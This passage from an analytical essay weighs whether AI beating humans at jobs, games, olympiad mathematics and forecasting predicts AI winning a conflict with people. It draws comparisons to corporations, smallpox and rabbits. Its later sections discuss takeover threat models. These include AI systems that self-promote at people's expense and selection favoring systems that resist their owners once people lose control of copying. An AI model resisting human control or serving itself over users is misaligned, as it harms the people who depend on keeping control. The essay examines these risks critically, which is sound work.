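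These cases don't support the fear that whatever spreads fastest will win a war. Smallpox spread among people for many centuries, but it couldn't plan, and governments eradicated it within a couple of decades once they organized a worldwide vaccination campaign. Rabbits were harder to deal with, and Australia still has many of them, but humans still run the country. A self-copying AI system that could also plan would be much more dangerous than either. The extra danger would come from its ability to plan, which we can't measure by watching how fast it spreads.

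### Corporations

Corporations are the best example of something that outperforms people without displacing them. Boeing can design and build an airliner, which no individual can do. Grace takes a common argument for AI risk and replaces "AI" with "corporation" throughout. Corporations pursue goals that differ from ours and can do far more than any one of us, so by the same reasoning they should have taken control of the future from humanity. They cause serious problems, but few people expect them to end the human race.

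She lists three possible replies: corporations consist of humans and so can be reined in, they aren't smart enough, and they aren't coherent enough.

I think the most important difference between companies and AI is that companies consist of people. A company that decided to poison the world's drinking water would need thousands of employees to carry out the plan, and they depend on that water, as do its executives and shareholders. Some employees would refuse, and others would call a newspaper.

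A corporation's dependence on human staff doesn't protect outsiders very well. The East India Company had its own army and ruled much of India for its shareholders' benefit, and most of its soldiers were Indian. A corporation can do terrible things to other people if it pays its staff well enough, but it is harder for it to do something terrible to everyone, which would include its staff.

The protection also weakens as companies replace their staff with AI, which is close to Kulveit and colleagues' worry that people's influence depends on being needed. Corporations have a long and mostly reassuring history, but they were safe because they relied on employees who could refuse orders, and a fully automated company would have no employees.

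The other two replies also have some merit. Corporations do an enormous amount of work, but on some problems they are no better than their best employee. Grace notes that if nobody alive can solve a mathematical problem, then society can't either, however many mathematicians it has. An AI system could exceed that limit. The people in a corporation also want different things. A department head, for example, may care more about her budget than about the firm. A million copies of one AI system might work together much more smoothly, though they might not.

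Grace and Young suggest that people could handle AI systems the way they handle companies, by keeping track of which ones are trustworthy and making them compete for users. This would help most with systems whose misbehavior people can notice in time to switch.

Corporations are therefore good evidence against the general claim that anything more capable than a person will displace people, but they are much weaker evidence about AI that can operate without people.

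### Wins in games, tests and forecasting

The evidence people cite most often for AI outcompeting humans comes from staged contests. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. This was good evidence that machines could learn a skill that experts had trouble putting into words. It was weak evidence of general capability because a narrow tool like AlphaGo could win at Go, so the win was not much more likely if general capability was coming than if it wasn't.

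The 2026 mathematics results are better evidence about other contests, since mathematics is useful for so many other things. In July 2026, AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* that AI systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu had perfect scores on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Seven of the 666 human contestants did too. But we can't tell from a perfect score how much better the systems are than those seven, because no higher score is possible.

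Forecasting is closer to what a strategist does. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). No AI had won it before. In another comparison, on questions from May to August, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question. Ben Wilson counts this as a statistical tie in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026). The gap was about as small in the spring, but was 20 points a year before that.

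Of these three, the forecasting results should change our views the most, because the questions cover many subjects and nobody can look up the answers. A system that forecasts as well as professionals probably knows a lot about how the world works, which is a large part of general capability.

All of these contests still leave out things that matter in the others.

The rules are fixed. As in CICERO's games of Diplomacy, nobody can win by switching off an opponent or changing the rules halfway through.

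Some contests have a clear score. An olympiad problem has a marking scheme, and a forecasting question resolves on a set date, but in many jobs it takes years to learn whether a decision was good. Grace adds that employers may prefer a person even when AI does equally good work, because they can't tell what the AI will do in untested situations.

Both teams in Dota 2 have equal access to resources. Outside such contests, intelligence alone seems to bring only a modest advantage. Grace cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence. She also notes that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world, though AI could surpass humans in capability by much more than Mensa members surpass other people.

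People in a conflict would also have AI of their own. If forecasting bots become far better than professionals, generals will consult the bots, and an AI system trying to outwit the generals would need to outperform them and their bots together.

### How well each bridge holds up

The arguments in earlier sections use five main steps from one contest to another.

| Step | Bridging premise | Support |
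|---|---|---|
| Labor competition to resource competition | People whose work is worth less than their upkeep will lose the land, food and energy they need | Strong for horses. Plausible for people with no property and no political influence, weak for everyone else |
| Labor competition to strategic conflict | Employers give AI control of weapons or infrastructure as well as work, and the AI has aims worth fighting for | The first half is plausible. Success at work is hardly evidence for the second |
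| Competition between adopters to natural selection | Organizations use different AI systems, developers copy the ones that succeed, and buyers can't detect harmful traits | Good for copying. Mixed for harmful traits, which depend on what buyers can check |
| Natural selection to strategic conflict | The traits that help AI spread include a motive to fight people and the ability to win | Weak while people control copying, stronger if they lose control of it |
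| Tests to labor competition | Tests measure what employers pay for, and employers trust AI enough to use it | Moderate. Best where work is well defined and easy to check |

Tests are probably the most useful of these as evidence, since a system that can't pass a programming test is unlikely to replace programmers. But passing may not be enough to replace them, since AI agents failed most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

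Competition among firms that adopt AI does not necessarily lead to selection among AI systems. If a thousand rival firms all use the same system, competition can ruin half of them without changing which AI systems exist. Hendrycks describes an optimistic scenario, which he considers highly improbable, in which one trustworthy lab sells a safe system to everybody at a reasonable price and nobody bothers to build another. However fiercely the firms in that scenario competed, there would be no other AI systems for selection to favor.

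When many different AI systems compete, the outcome depends heavily on whether buyers can see what they are getting. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) model an economy in which some machines promote themselves instead of serving people. Unless AI is perfectly transparent, these machines destabilize every efficient outcome, and the only stable equilibrium under competition reduces consumption to catastrophic levels. This is the strongest theoretical support for the step, and it contradicts the hope that markets will eliminate bad machines. But perfect transparency is a very demanding condition, and in practice we would want to know how bad things get when buyers can detect most self-promotion but not all of it.

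Whether evidence about selection carries over to conflict depends mostly on who controls copying. Boudry and Friederich's domesticated AI would gain little from planning to attack its owners, because they decide what gets copied. Hendrycks expects people to lose control, partly because AI systems will take over the work of developing their successors, and a new generation might then take minutes. If people did lose control, selection could favor systems that resist them. Those systems would still have to be good enough at fighting to win, and in the bargaining model even a side that could win may prefer a deal.

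Competition for jobs is not a reliable guide to conflict between AI and humans. AI could take every job without plotting against anyone, and a system able to take over could do so while everyone was still employed. Whether people keep control of missiles, power stations and off switches matters more than whether they keep their jobs.
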